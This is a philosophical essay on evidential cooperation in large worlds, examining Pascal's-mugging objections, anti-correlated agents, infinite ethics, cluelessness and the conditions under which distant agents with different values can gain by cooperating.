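*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue in which a mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a much larger payment later. Pascal replies that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. The mugger then offers to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days of life. Pascal counts value in happy days and puts no upper limit on it. The mugger calculates that the deal leaves Pascal almost 100 happy days better off in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet. That figure implies a chance of about one in 10 quadrillion that the magic is real.

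Pascal's first reply doesn't protect him, because the promise can grow faster than its credibility shrinks. Yudkowsky explained why in an earlier blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. Suppose a claim becomes less probable roughly in line with the length of its description. Raising 3 to the power 3^3 gives about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more symbol in his notation gives a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. The description is barely longer, so the claim should be only slightly less probable, but the stakes are vastly larger.

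In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred accept this objection for someone who has very high credence in CDT, thinks that only her causal effects are real, and acts on ECL solely because she would have far more influence if she were wrong. They too are uncomfortable with wagering on a view one finds absurd, but they reply that nobody should be that confident in CDT.

They don't say how much confidence is too much. A credence of 14.5 per cent in EDT, which the earlier arithmetic about XOR blackmail allowed, is clearly too high for the wager to be a Pascal's mugging, and people take even a 1 per cent chance seriously when they insure a house. But one in nine trillion is low enough to raise that worry. So the wager seems safe for someone moderately unsure of CDT, but it shouldn't move someone with good grounds for near-certainty in CDT, whatever the arithmetic implies.

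### A small influence on very many agents

A convinced evidentialist might still think her influence on any one stranger is tiny. Nguyen and Aldred deny that acting on this influence would be a case of Pascal's mugging. If she certainly influences each stranger a little, the small effects add up to a large one. If she instead has a small chance of influencing each stranger's choice, she can still be confident of influencing many of them, as long as the chances are somewhat independent.

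Oesterheld illustrates this with a box of 1,000,000 balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. The expected number of blue balls is 1,000, and the actual number is almost certainly between 800 and 1,200. The probability that there are none is 0.999^1,000,000, or less than one in 10^434. Similarly, if cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, the expected number of cooperators rises by 10 million.

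Independence is essential here. If someone instead filled the box after rolling a thousand-sided die, using only blue balls on a 1 and no blue balls otherwise, each ball would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, and the expected number would still be 1,000. But the box would have a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no blue balls. Someone who simply maximises expected value would treat the two boxes alike, while someone who objects to betting on long shots would treat them differently, because the second has the structure of a mugging.

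Nguyen and Aldred think an evidentialist faces the second box only if she has a low probability of influencing all the strangers and a high probability of influencing none. They consider this view unlikely unless it comes from confidence in CDT. But it could also come from DiGiovanni's suspicion that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, which, if correct, would apply to all the strangers with other values at once. Someone who gave this suspicion a probability of 90 per cent would have one chance in ten of a large influence. Acting on that chance would be a gamble, but not much like Pascal's mugging. The comparison would be much closer if she gave it 99.9999 per cent, which would leave a chance of one in a million.

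Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, uses the same statistics to argue that an evidentialist who cares about everyone equally should in practice just maximise expected value, even if they dislike risk. The paper considers a choice between saving one person for certain and spinning a roulette wheel with a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. Spinning saves slightly more people on average (38/37, or about 1.03), but many people would prefer the certain rescue. Now suppose that a million agents choose as you do. If they all take the certain option, they save 1,000,000 people. If they all spin, they save about 1,027,000, and the chance that they save more than 1,000,000 is over 99.99 per cent, because the risks average out across the universe.

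His argument assumes EDT, which the wager can't do. EDT is either true for every agent or false for every agent, so a 1 per cent credence in it is more like the die than the independent balls. However many correlated agents there are, a hedger who is 99 per cent confident in CDT thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that she is giving something up for nothing. This is why Nguyen and Aldred can consistently accept the mugging objection when the credence is tiny and reject it when the influence is tiny.

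Even under EDT, some risks don't average out. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* points out that correlated agents will tend to share biases, and that some facts, such as how hard it is to make AI safe or whether a kind of creature is conscious, may be much the same everywhere. If there is a 5 per cent chance that insects can suffer, a policy of helping insects has a 5 per cent chance of doing good all over the universe and otherwise does no good anywhere. The commenter advises calculating the total separately for each possible state of such a shared factor, and only then weighting the totals by their probabilities. Wilkinson allows for outcomes that depend on one another, but he assumes that the dependence fades as agents get further apart. That assumption seems right for luck and local circumstances but wrong for facts about consciousness.

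### Agents who choose the opposite way

The wager also requires the altruist's choice to take one box to be good news about other agents on balance. Anti-correlated agents, who tend to take two boxes when she takes one, make the news worse, and so do evil twins, who take the same boxes as she does but use the contents against her values. In Moral Newcomb, each correlated agent on whom she has an influence of 1 percentage point adds 0.088 lives to the stakes on EDT, and each opposed agent of either kind can subtract as much. If the two groups were equally large, the stakes on EDT would fall back to 8.8 lives, and with 1 per cent credence in EDT she should take both boxes.

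MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance between correlated and opposed agents would be a striking coincidence. A small surplus is enough to tip the decision. If there are a million other agents, 500,513 correlated and 499,487 opposed, the surplus of 1,026 is just sufficient for her to take one box. If the opposed agents outnumber the correlated ones, she should still follow EDT, but it would recommend taking both boxes.

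A critic on a forum answered that a surplus doesn't help someone who has no idea whether correlated or opposed agents are in the majority. EDT uses the agent's own credences. Suppose she thinks a surplus of 100,000 correlated agents is as likely as a surplus of 100,000 opposed ones. The first would add 8,800 lives to the stakes and the second would subtract 8,800, so the expected change is zero. The critic compared this to the usual reply to Pascal's original wager about God, in which the possible rewards for belief and for unbelief cancel out.

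This answer to the argument from coincidence seems sound, but it works only if the altruist's credences are almost perfectly balanced. If she is 51 per cent confident that the surplus is on the correlated side, the expected change is 0.51 × 8,800 − 0.49 × 8,800 = 176 lives, and she needs only 90.2.

The dispute therefore depends on whether she has any evidence about who is in the majority. The critic was thinking mainly of evil twins. Since any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with any goals, the critic saw no reason to expect more agents with her values than with the opposite ones, especially once the universe contains artificial minds. Another forum user replied that she knows of at least one agent who shares both her values and her way of deciding, herself, and doesn't know of any evil twin. Values and ways of deciding are probably also correlated to some extent.

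The critic then discussed this with Oesterheld, who thought that positively correlated agents are probably more numerous, partly because of evolutionary pressures. The critic came to agree and admitted having no argument that hostile artificial minds would be the majority.

A second post, which grew out of that discussion, asked whether EDT would still have higher stakes even if the credences were perfectly balanced, because it would favour finding out which group is larger. Suppose 60 per cent of the agents are good twins, who share her values, and 40 per cent are evil twins. If everyone investigates successfully, each group learns whether it is the majority. The two groups then have different evidence, so they no longer have reason to expect their choices to match. Each group considers only its own members and takes one box. The critic suspected that the expected benefits and harms of investigating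 would cancel out in advance, and settled on the simpler answer that the credences shouldn't be balanced.

A reply to the second post weakens one of the grounds for that answer. According to the reply, the way of updating on one's own existence that fits best with EDT gives practically no reason to think one is in the majority. The altruist would then need other evidence. Wilkinson appeals to the other people the altruist knows, many of whom have preferences and reasoning fairly similar to hers, and thinks it would be surprising if most agents she hasn't met were anti-correlated with her.

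Oesterheld had already given reasons to expect few anti-correlated agents. If you estimated that 0.1 per cent of the evolved agents who have thought about ECL cooperate, and then learned that one of them, chosen at random, does, you would presumably raise your estimate a little. Negative correlation would require you to lower it. Evolution is also unlikely to produce minds that reason as you do and then reverse the conclusion.

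His other argument is mathematical. Write 1 for cooperating and 0 for refusing. The covariance of two agents' choices measures whether they tend to go together. It is at most 1/4, when the choices always match and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and at least −1/4, when they always differ. Large groups can't consist entirely of opposites. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always match. More generally, the variance of the number of cooperators among n agents can't be negative, and each agent contributes at most 1/4 to it directly, so:

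n/4 + n(n − 1) × (average covariance) ≥ 0

The average covariance is therefore at least −1/(4(n − 1)). An average agent's covariances with the n − 1 others sum to between −1/4 and (n − 1)/4. With a billion agents, the sum could be as high as 250 million but no lower than −0.25. An agent who is unsure of the sign thus has much more at stake if positive correlations dominate.

Oesterheld notes that the details depend on the probabilities one assigns to the various covariances, and that the argument assumes one is not special. A lone contrarian among a billion conformists would be opposed to all of them. The bound also concerns choices, not values, so it doesn't rule out evil twins, whose choices match the altruist's perfectly. To assess that risk, she has to rely on evidence about what other agents want. A commenter on the second forum post didn't expect civilisations to agree on whether rooms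 look better in red or green, but did expect most evolved agents to prefer happiness to suffering. If so, an altruist who wants people cured of a fatal disease has less to fear from evil twins than someone with more idiosyncratic goals.

### When the totals are infinite

If the universe is infinite and every physically possible arrangement of matter recurs in it, the altruist has infinitely many exact copies. This seems to guarantee enough correlated agents for the wager, but it also makes the total number of people saved infinite whichever choice the copies make. If they all take one box, each saves ten people, and if they all take two, each saves one. Standard arithmetic treats the two infinite totals as equal, so EDT would be indifferent. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) discuss the general problem of "infinitarian paralysis", in which many theories that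 add up value seem to imply that no available option is better than any other.

MacAskill and colleagues avoid the paralysis with a principle from the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. It compares worlds by the value inside a region around the altruist that grows without limit. One world is better than another if, beyond some size, the region always contains more value in the first. If a region contains k copies, they save 10k people by taking one box and k people by taking two, so the world where they take one box is better. Frank Arntzenius extended the principle from worlds to acts by comparing the expected value in each region.

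This restores the wager. An altruist with 1 per cent credence in EDT and an influence of 1 percentage point on each correlated agent should take one box if there are more than 1,025 such agents. The region eventually contains more than that and keeps growing.

The same reasoning works for any credence in EDT above zero, since a large enough region always makes up for a smaller credence. MacAskill and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the result no longer depends on exactly how the scales of the two theories compare. But it also makes the mugging objection more serious, because even someone with a credence of one in 10^100 in EDT would have to take one box. Anyone who objects to the finite wager at a credence of one in nine trillion has at least as much reason to object here.

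The altruist may also doubt that the universe is infinite. Wilkinson thinks even a probability of 0.001 is enough to rule out caution about risk for an evidentialist, because an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. He argues it would be bizarre to deny this when the probability is 10 or 50 per cent, and he suspects physics justifies a high probability. At 0.001, the reasoning again relies on a small probability of an unlimited reward.

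A further difficulty with growing regions is that the verdict can depend on where people are. Suppose correlated agents (C) and anti-correlated agents (A) are equally easy to influence, and that as the region grows it takes them in this order:

C C A C C A C C A …

Among the first 3,000 agents, 2,000 are correlated and 1,000 are anti-correlated, and the surplus keeps increasing. One box is better. Now move the same agents, along with the people they save, into a different order:

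A A C A A C A A C …

Both sequences contain infinitely many agents of each type, so there are enough of each to fill the second pattern. But that pattern has a surplus of anti-correlated agents, so taking two boxes is better.

Expected value in growing regions conflicts with the Pareto principle, as MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. The principle holds that if two worlds contain exactly the same people and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second, the first is at least as good. Moving people without changing anyone's welfare therefore can't make a world better or worse, so it shouldn't change which act is best.

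Without anti-correlated agents, the Pareto principle would support the wager. If all the altruist's copies take one box, everyone who would otherwise have been cured is still cured, and so are infinitely many others. The conflict arises because anti-correlated agents leave some people worse off when she takes one box. ECL would often leave some people worse off even without anti-correlated agents, since cooperating moves resources from some beneficiaries to others.

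Someone could keep the Pareto principle and give up comparing regions. But MacAskill and colleagues cite Amanda Askell's result that the principle, together with some other plausible assumptions, implies that a great many infinite worlds can't be compared at all. They therefore conclude only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view on which the wager works.

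Another such view, proposed by Bostrom, represents infinite totals with hyperreal numbers. These extend the ordinary numbers so that one infinite total can be larger than another and can be multiplied by a probability. A further approach, UDASSA, keeps the total finite by giving each person a weight that shrinks with the length of the computer program needed to pick that person out. Nguyen and Aldred note that both approaches, like growing regions, can rank cooperation above defection, but they find none of the three fully satisfactory. They conclude that infinite ethics causes trouble for everything, not for ECL in particular.

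That may be too generous to ECL. According to CDT, the altruist's choice in Moral Newcomb makes a difference of one life, and two worlds that differ only in whether one person survives are easy to rank. But according to EDT, her choice bears on infinitely many lives, and the principles start to conflict in such cases. Nguyen and Aldred themselves mention that Bostrom's "causal approach" is an exception to their claim and does create special trouble for ECL.

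However, the causalist's position is easier only if the effects of her acts stay limited. In *Chaos, add infinitum*, Wilkinson starts from the fact that small acts often have lasting, unpredictable consequences. Saving one person can change who is born for many generations. In a universe that is infinite in time as well as space, such changes may never end. Wilkinson argues that the available solutions to the problems of unpredictable effects and of infinite totals fail when the two occur together.

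### Effects nobody can foresee

Unpredictable effects are also a problem in a finite universe. Philosophers call someone clueless when she can't say whether the overall effects of an act are good or bad, even in expectation. ECL seems to make this worse, because in a large world an altruist's choice may be evidence about agents so strange that she can't tell whether the evidence is good or bad news. Those implications could outweigh all the ones she understands.

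Nguyen and Aldred reply that ignoring ECL doesn't make these effects go away. If acausal influence is real, someone who works on farm animal welfare has it too, and her work is as much evidence about strange agents as a deliberate attempt at cooperation would be. Cluelessness is then a problem for all altruists, and no special reason to avoid ECL. This defends ECL against rival projects, but it gives no reason to think that cooperating does more good than harm.

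An altruist might try to escape cluelessness through a wager of her own. She knows what to do if she has no acausal effects and is clueless otherwise, so she may as well assume that she has none. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with this because someone who always assumed that she wasn't clueless would have to accept many other strange wagers.

A commenter on their text gives a numerical reason why the escape fails. Suppose an altruist is 90 per cent confident that there is no acausal influence, in which case some act has an expected value of 10^20. She gives acausal influence the other 10 per cent. If it exists, she can't settle on one expected value for the act, only on a range from −5 × 10^50 to 10^51. Her overall estimate is then:

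Lower end: 0.1 × (−5 × 10^50) + 0.9 × 10^20 ≈ −5 × 10^49

Upper end: 0.1 × 10^51 + 0.9 × 10^20 ≈ 10^50

The known benefit of 10^20 is too small to show in the rounded figures. It would guarantee a positive result only if her credence in acausal influence were below about 2 × 10^-31. So being fairly confident in CDT doesn't allow her to ignore the possibility that leaves her clueless.

The example uses the same common scale for CDT and EDT as the wager does. The commenter allows that someone who rejects such comparisons might reach a different result, depending on how she deals with uncertainty between theories. But a supporter of the wager relies on these comparisons. If she argues that enormous stakes on EDT should outweigh modest ones on CDT, she has to accept that enormous uncertainty on EDT outweighs them too. The wager can then show that EDT should determine her choice without showing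 which choice EDT recommends.

She could insist on a single best estimate instead of a range. The commenter thinks it would be suspicious if that estimate were almost exactly zero, because any small piece of evidence for or against an act gets multiplied across the whole universe. An evidentialist who uses a single estimate would therefore nearly always favor one act over another, but she might do so on very slight evidence about agents she knows almost nothing about.

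Nguyen and Aldred also consider someone who thinks her acausal effects cancel out as long as she pursues ordinary causal goals, and become unpredictable only when she pursues acausal ones. They find this position odd and probably mistaken. They add that anyone worried about it might have a reason to do foundational research on ECL or on cluelessness.

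## Whether evidential decision theory itself favours cooperating with other values

An altruist could be certain of EDT and still have no reason to help distant agents with other values. If she gives up something she values to help them, she should expect some distant agents who share her values to do the same, and she counts that as a loss. EDT favours cooperating only if the help she should then expect from agents with other values outweighs that loss.

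### Adding up the good and bad news

A simple inequality makes the comparison explicit. It is only an illustration and does not come from any published model of ECL. Suppose that:

- N distant agents have other values. Each brings the altruist b units of value if it cooperates, and her own cooperation raises her credence that it does so by q.
- M distant agents share her values. Each costs her c units if it cooperates, because it spends resources on other agents' goals, and her own cooperation raises her credence that it does so by r.
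- Cooperating costs her c units in her own world too, and her credence in EDT is p.

On CDT, cooperating is worth −c. On EDT, it is worth Nqb − Mrc − c. Weighting these by 1 − p and p and adding them up gives p(Nqb − Mrc) − c, so she should cooperate if:

p(Nqb − Mrc) > c

Suppose an agent's influence on each of a million agents with other values is 0.01, and each of them would bring her 1 unit by cooperating. If she cooperates, she expects 10,000 more of them to cooperate, which brings her 10,000 units. Another 10,000 agents share her values, and each of them gives up 10 units by cooperating, as she does. If her influence on each of these is also 0.01, she expects 100 more of them to cooperate, which loses 1,000 units. The net gain is 9,000 units, compared with the 10 she gives up herself. A credence in EDT above 10/9,000, or about 0.11 per cent, is therefore enough to favour cooperating.

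Now suppose her influence on the agents who share her values is 0.2. If she cooperates, she expects 2,000 more of them to cooperate, a loss of 20,000 units that outweighs the gain of 10,000. EDT now recommends refusing, as CDT does, so her credence in EDT no longer affects the decision.

| Influence on agents who share her values (r) | Net gain on EDT before her own cost | Credence in EDT above which she should cooperate |
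|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.09 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.099 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0 | None is enough |
| 0.2 | −10,000 | None is enough |

An altruist who is certain of EDT and one who gives it 10 per cent credence should act differently only if r is between 0.099 and 0.0999.

She is unlikely to know r so precisely. Suppose she thinks it is either 0.01 or 0.2. If she is certain of EDT, she should cooperate as long as she gives the higher figure a probability below 47.3 per cent. If her credence in EDT is only 10 per cent, the limit is 46.8 per cent. Reducing her credence in EDT from 100 to 10 per cent therefore matters about as much as raising the probability she gives the higher figure by half a percentage point.

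A larger universe doesn't help her decide. If both groups were a thousand times as large, a credence of about one in 900,000 would be enough when r is 0.01, but when r is 0.2 the loss on EDT would grow to 10 million units. Once the groups are large, the decision depends on whether Nqb exceeds Mrc. With these figures, Nqb is larger if her influence on agents who share her values is less than ten times her influence on the others. The earlier calculation based on Treutlein's model assumed the two influences were equal.

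The inequality treats b and c as fixed, so having more agents with her own values always counts against cooperating. That may be too simple. According to a comment on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to ECL by Nguyen and Aldred, what an agent can contribute probably depends on how diverse the agents' values are, and this can reverse the effect in some models.

### Why similar reasoners may want the same things

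DiGiovanni's post from December 2025 sketches a model of decision-making in which agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, so r is plausibly much larger than q. He doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide those of advanced superintelligences either.

Jim Buhler argued for a similar conclusion in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in 2023. By the time he posted it, he no longer agreed with all of it and thought DiGiovanni had made the same case better elsewhere. It is still useful because it lays out the argument in steps.

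Buhler imagines Alice, who wants to spend her career preventing suffering on a vast scale and wonders whether ECL should change her plans. She would need to know roughly what her correlated agents value. She could try to find out by assuming that they are typical of everyone in the universe who cooperates for evidential reasons, and working out what such agents tend to want.

Buhler rejects this assumption because he thinks correlation is much harder to achieve than supporters of ECL suppose. Two agents must accept compatible decision theories, have received compatible evidence, and process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs from the same evidence. Human beliefs are fragile in this respect, since what someone concludes from a new fact might depend on their mood or on who told them. Buhler argues that when two agents meet all these conditions, the most likely explanation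 is a similar origin, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture. A similar origin probably also gives them similar values.

Buhler supports this with an example in which Alice, after lunch, plays one prisoner's dilemma against her pre-lunch self and another against a randomly chosen evidential cooperator from somewhere in the universe with whom she shares no origin. Her choice is surely more likely to correlate with that of her earlier self. He compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have common ancestors.

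The lunch example makes it plausible that r is larger than q, but it doesn't show that most of Alice's correlated agents have a similar origin. That also depends on how many agents of each kind there are. Suppose she has a 50 per cent chance of being correlated with any agent of similar origin and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correlated with any stranger. If there are a million strangers for every agent of similar origin, she should expect 200 correlated strangers for every correlated agent of similar origin, so over 99 per cent of her correlated agents are strangers. If there are only a thousand, strangers make up about 17 per cent of her correlated agents. The comparison with animals also leaves out how many agents of each kind there are. Related species are common on Earth, but agents in disconnected regions can at most have similar histories, and nobody knows how common such histories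 are.

Buhler also doubts a weaker assumption, that the correlated agents whose values differ from Alice's are typical of evidential cooperators in general. Such agents must have reached their decisions in one of the few ways that lead to correlation with Alice, and it would be surprising if agents were equally likely to do so whatever their values. Alice could try to simulate how such agents reach their decisions, but he thinks an accurate simulation would probably use more resources than she could gain, and a crude one would mislead her.

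This ignorance lowers b in the inequality. If Alice guesses badly at what others want, that is evidence that they guess badly at what she wants. When r is 0.01, EDT favours cooperating only if each partner brings her more than about 0.1 units on average. If a correct guess would bring her 1 unit, but partners guess correctly only one time in twenty, each brings her an average of 0.05 units, so she should refuse even if she is certain of EDT.

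Buhler concludes that Alice should assume ECL makes no difference to her plans until someone gives her good evidence that it does. He thinks acting on it now is much more likely to get her exploited than to benefit her. This is sensible advice if her attempts to help would go that badly wrong. But ignorance alone doesn't support it, because not knowing whether Nqb is larger than Mrc is no reason to think it is smaller.

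Alice may also need to estimate how many strangers would cooperate whatever she did. Buhler examines this in *Appendix*, a companion to his earlier post about prisoner's dilemmas. With payoffs like Ada's, Alice should cooperate if the probability that her choice and Bob's are correlated is above 1/3. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 5 instead of 4, the probability must exceed (g + 1)/(g + 3), where g is the chance that Bob cooperates if their choices aren't correlated. This threshold rises from 1/3 when g is 0 to 1/2 when g is 1.

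With the original payoffs, g drops out because each player's act adds a fixed amount to each total, whatever the other does. The inequality for distant agents relies on the same simplification, and would need an extra estimate if, for example, help from strangers became less valuable as more of them gave it.

### When both sides have to gain

The inequality includes only the altruist's gains. Her partners must also decide whether they would gain by cooperating, and if they expect to lose, her cooperation is hardly evidence that they will cooperate. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden asks when two sides can both expect to gain from cooperating, even if they have very different options.

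Finnveden starts with a case in which Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. They choose separately, and each thinks that following a deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice therefore expects following the deal to bring her half of what Bob would send, which exceeds her $1 if he would send more than $2. Bob expects it to bring him half of $5, so he expects to gain if he sends less than $2.50. If he sends $2.33, they each expect to gain about $0.17, and Finnveden thinks this equal division of the gains could be the most natural choice.

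Call an agent's leverage the amount it gives the other agent for each unit it gives up. Alice's leverage is 5 and Bob's is 1. If at least one of them can adjust how much they give, a deal is possible when:

Alice's influence on Bob × Bob's influence on Alice × Alice's leverage × Bob's leverage > 1

Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25.

The condition changes in a large universe. In Finnveden's example, Alice wants only paperclips and Bob wants only staples. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, so she can make six staples by giving up one paperclip. Bob pays $6 to make either, so he gives up one staple for each paperclip he makes. If Alice and Bob each have an influence of 0.1 on the other and nobody else is involved, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, and no deal is possible.

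Now suppose there are huge numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob. Each has an influence of 0.1 on every agent of the other type and 0.2 on every agent of its own type. What Alice gives up in her own universe hardly matters any more. Her main cost is that other paperclip makers become more likely to make staples. Each influence on the other type therefore has to be divided by the influence on one's own type:

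(0.1 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5

This is more than 1, so a deal is possible, although each agent's influence on the other type is no greater than before. The condition doesn't include the number of agents of each type. If one type is more numerous, each of its members can contribute less to a deal.

Finnveden's condition lets us calculate how much DiGiovanni's claim would matter. Suppose agents on both sides have 20 times as much influence on their own type as on the other. The two ratios then multiply to 1/400, so the leverages must multiply to more than 400. If the types are equally common, each cooperator must bring the other side more than 20 times what one of that side's own cooperators gives up. If agents have only twice as much influence on their own type, the benefit need only be more than twice what that cooperator gives up.

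In Oesterheld's example, an agent gives up 1 unit of value to create 100 units by the values of others. This would pass even the stricter test if the others had equally good opportunities. So a strong correlation with agents who share one's values would rule out most small exchanges but could leave a few very favourable ones.

The altruist in the first calculation might find it hard to satisfy her partners, since they outnumber agents with her values by 100 to 1. If all the influences are equal, each agent with her values has to benefit the partners by more than 100 times what one partner gives up, measured by the partners' values. The partners could accept less if they also gave up less.

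Finnveden assumes for simplicity that all agents of a type are in the same situation, and that everyone knows the relevant facts and knows that the others know them. He is optimistic that cooperation could survive some variation and uncertainty, though fair deals would be harder to find. Disagreement about how many agents there are of each type could prevent a deal. If agents treat their own existence as evidence that their type is common, each side may believe that it is the majority and expect more from each partner than the other side will give.

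Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, also assumes that if an agent could have a large enough impact beyond the region she can causally affect, her values would make that impact dominate her choice between acts. Someone who cares mostly about her own surroundings can't treat what she gives up there as negligible.

### Influence that nobody can measure

The influences in these calculations are based on credences, which makes them subjective in a stronger sense than most estimates. Ada's influence on Bea is the difference between two credences about what Bea will do, one for each choice Ada might make. Ada makes only one choice, so Bea's behaviour can test at most one of these credences. If Bea lived in a remote region of the universe, Ada couldn't test either of them.

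Two careful people could therefore agree about everything they can observe and still disagree about how much influence they have, and later observations need not resolve the disagreement. Some estimates are still better than others, since learning that two agents use almost the same procedure should normally raise one's estimate. But intelligent agents could settle on different ways of judging similarity without ever finding evidence of a mistake.

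Such a difference could cause cooperation to fail. Suppose Ada thinks her influence on Bea is 0.5, while Bea thinks hers on Ada is 0.2. The threshold in their dilemma is 1/3, so Ada gives and Bea keeps. Ada gets nothing and Bea gets 4. Even if they later learn the result, Ada can believe that Bea would have been even less likely to give if Ada had kept, and Bea can believe that keeping made little difference. If Ada had known Bea's estimate, she would have expected Bea to keep whatever Ada did, and Ada's influence would have been close to zero.

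An agent therefore has to estimate both its own influence and how much influence the others think they have. Finnveden wonders whether his approach still works when everyone is making wild guesses about other agents' beliefs, including their beliefs about still others. There is some hope that it does, because agents need good methods for predicting complicated procedures in cases where they can check the answer. If only a few methods work well, capable agents might converge on similar ones and use them to judge their influence, though nobody knows how far this convergence would go.

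### Which act counts as cooperating

Two agents who agree about their influence may still disagree about what cooperation requires. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred describe a distant agent who can pay $1 to give you $10, while you can send any amount in return. The agent has a clear cooperative option, but you don't know what amount would make the agent most likely to pay.

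It may also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the agent can also give you $1 at no cost to itself. You might regard this as the default, so that the agent cooperates only by giving you the $10, while the agent might regard leaving you with nothing as the default. You could then have very different ideas about which of your acts correspond to which of the agent's. Treutlein's bargaining model is one attempt to identify a compromise that agents in such a situation would find independently.

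Nguyen and Aldred mention unpublished work according to which the problem of differing options is serious enough to make ECL irrelevant. They disagree, because they think the problem lowers the expected value of acting on ECL, by adding uncertainty or reducing the number of possible partners, but does not make that value negligible.

Nguyen and Aldred's main reason is that agents with different options can still make the same general commitment: to do their best, from now on, to benefit the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. They are optimistic that many agents would find this commitment natural, that making it is possible, and that agents are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make it. If so, one agent's commitment is evidence that others make it, even if one can only produce staples and another can only reduce suffering.

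Finnveden has a similar idea. He counts thinking a thought or deciding by a certain procedure as an action, and proposes a procedure that any agent could follow. The agent looks for a joint policy that assigns an act to everyone and that each participant expects to serve her values better than pursuing them alone would. The policy should also divide the gains fairly and be easy for others to find. The argument for following this procedure doesn't depend on anyone's circumstances, so Finnveden thinks it plausible that agents' decisions to follow it are quite similar.

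This could partly answer DiGiovanni. If the argument for a general commitment persuades agents equally well whatever they value, the altruist's commitment may be about as good evidence about agents with other values as about agents who share hers, which would bring q closer to r. The gap would remain if agents who share her values are also more likely to assess such arguments as she does.

### Doubts about a general commitment

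A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* thinks the general commitment is crucial to how relevant ECL is to people. The idea made them somewhat more favourable to ECL but did not convince them. One of their doubts is that sincerely intending to do something doesn't make one's future self do it.

Suppose the altruist makes the commitment today, and next year she has a chance to do something that is much better for many other values than for her own. The commenter tentatively thinks that her doing it would not be evidence that distant agents commit themselves when they are in the position she is in today. Next year she will know that she is choosing the act for some reason other than simply maximising everyone's values. Her choice is then evidence about agents who face a similar concrete choice, not about agents who are deciding whether to commit, so the problem of differing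 options returns.

She could try to make her future self more inclined to help, for instance by spending a lot of time among people with different values. The commenter sees three difficulties. Changing her values irreversibly would be risky, since she might later reject the philosophical argument that led her to do it. An ideal agent could commit on the condition that the argument holds up, but a human can't. Choosing a specific method of changing herself is also weaker evidence about what others will do than making a general commitment, because the method is more peculiar to her situation. And the result might fall far short of the commitment she wanted to make.

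These difficulties mainly affect people, who are bad at binding themselves. An updateless agent would keep to the policy when the time came, and a civilisation might be able to build the commitment into its AI systems. Nguyen and Aldred regard trying to make future AI systems practise ECL as a natural cooperative act. A civilisation that genuinely tries to do this joins all the others that try, and even those that fail benefit, roughly speaking, from those that succeed. Under EDT, a superficial attempt is evidence that similar civilisations are making superficial attempts too.

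However, agents might also find narrower commitments natural. Finnveden describes a game in which his own procedure gives the wrong answer. It has three players, here called Ivy, Jan and Kim. Ivy can press a button that takes $1 each from herself and Kim and gives Jan $3. Jan can press a button that takes $1 each from himself and Kim and gives Ivy $3. Kim can pay $1 to give Ivy and Jan $1 each. All three can transfer money to one another.

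If only Ivy and Jan cooperate, they each gain $2 and Kim loses $2. If all three press their buttons, Ivy and Jan each gain $3 and Kim loses $3. Ivy and Jan need at least $2 each to do as well as they could without Kim, and Kim needs at least $0 to do as well as if nobody cooperated. That requires $4, but the group gains only $3 in total, so no transfers can satisfy all three. Taken literally, Finnveden's procedure predicts an outcome in which everyone gains, but he thinks it more likely that Ivy and Jan cooperate at Kim's expense.

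Distant agents might behave the same way. A group with compatible values could find "cooperate among ourselves" at least as natural as "cooperate with everyone who reasons like us". An altruist outside the group would then have less reason to make the broader commitment. She might still gain by helping. Kim, for example, would gain if Ivy and Jan were going to cooperate anyway but her help was evidence that they would compensate her.

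### Unequal influence and AI systems

An agent may have more influence on its partners than they have on it. Under Finnveden's condition for a deal between two agents, if Alice and Bob each have an influence of 0.5 on the other, their leverages must multiply to more than 4. If Bob's influence on Alice is only 0.1, the product must be more than 20, and if he has none, the two cannot make a deal with each other. A distant superintelligence that already knows what people on Earth have done might be in Bob's position.

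A larger group can sometimes avoid this problem. In the ring that Nguyen and Aldred describe, Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie, and Charlie influences Alice. Suppose each influence is 0.5 and each agent can pay $1 to give $3 to whoever influences it. Alice pays $1 to help Charlie and expects an extra $1.50 from Bob, so her expected gain is $0.50. The other two gain as much, although no two of them could have made a deal on their own.

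AI systems may be a large share of the possible partners. Nguyen and Aldred expect the agents who practise ECL to be a subset of the universe's evolved civilisations and artificial superintelligences. They also think ways of making decisions may fall into separate clusters, with agents able to influence only others in their own cluster. If so, human choices might be poor evidence about the choices of most AI systems.

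Humans may not all be in one cluster and AI systems in another. Another commenter on their text points out that reasoning about ECL can break a correlation. If someone resembles you in every way except that you base your decision on ECL and they don't, their decision may no longer correlate with yours. Your cooperation is then mainly evidence about agents who also take ECL reasoning seriously, and an AI system on the other side of the universe might do so more often than your neighbours.

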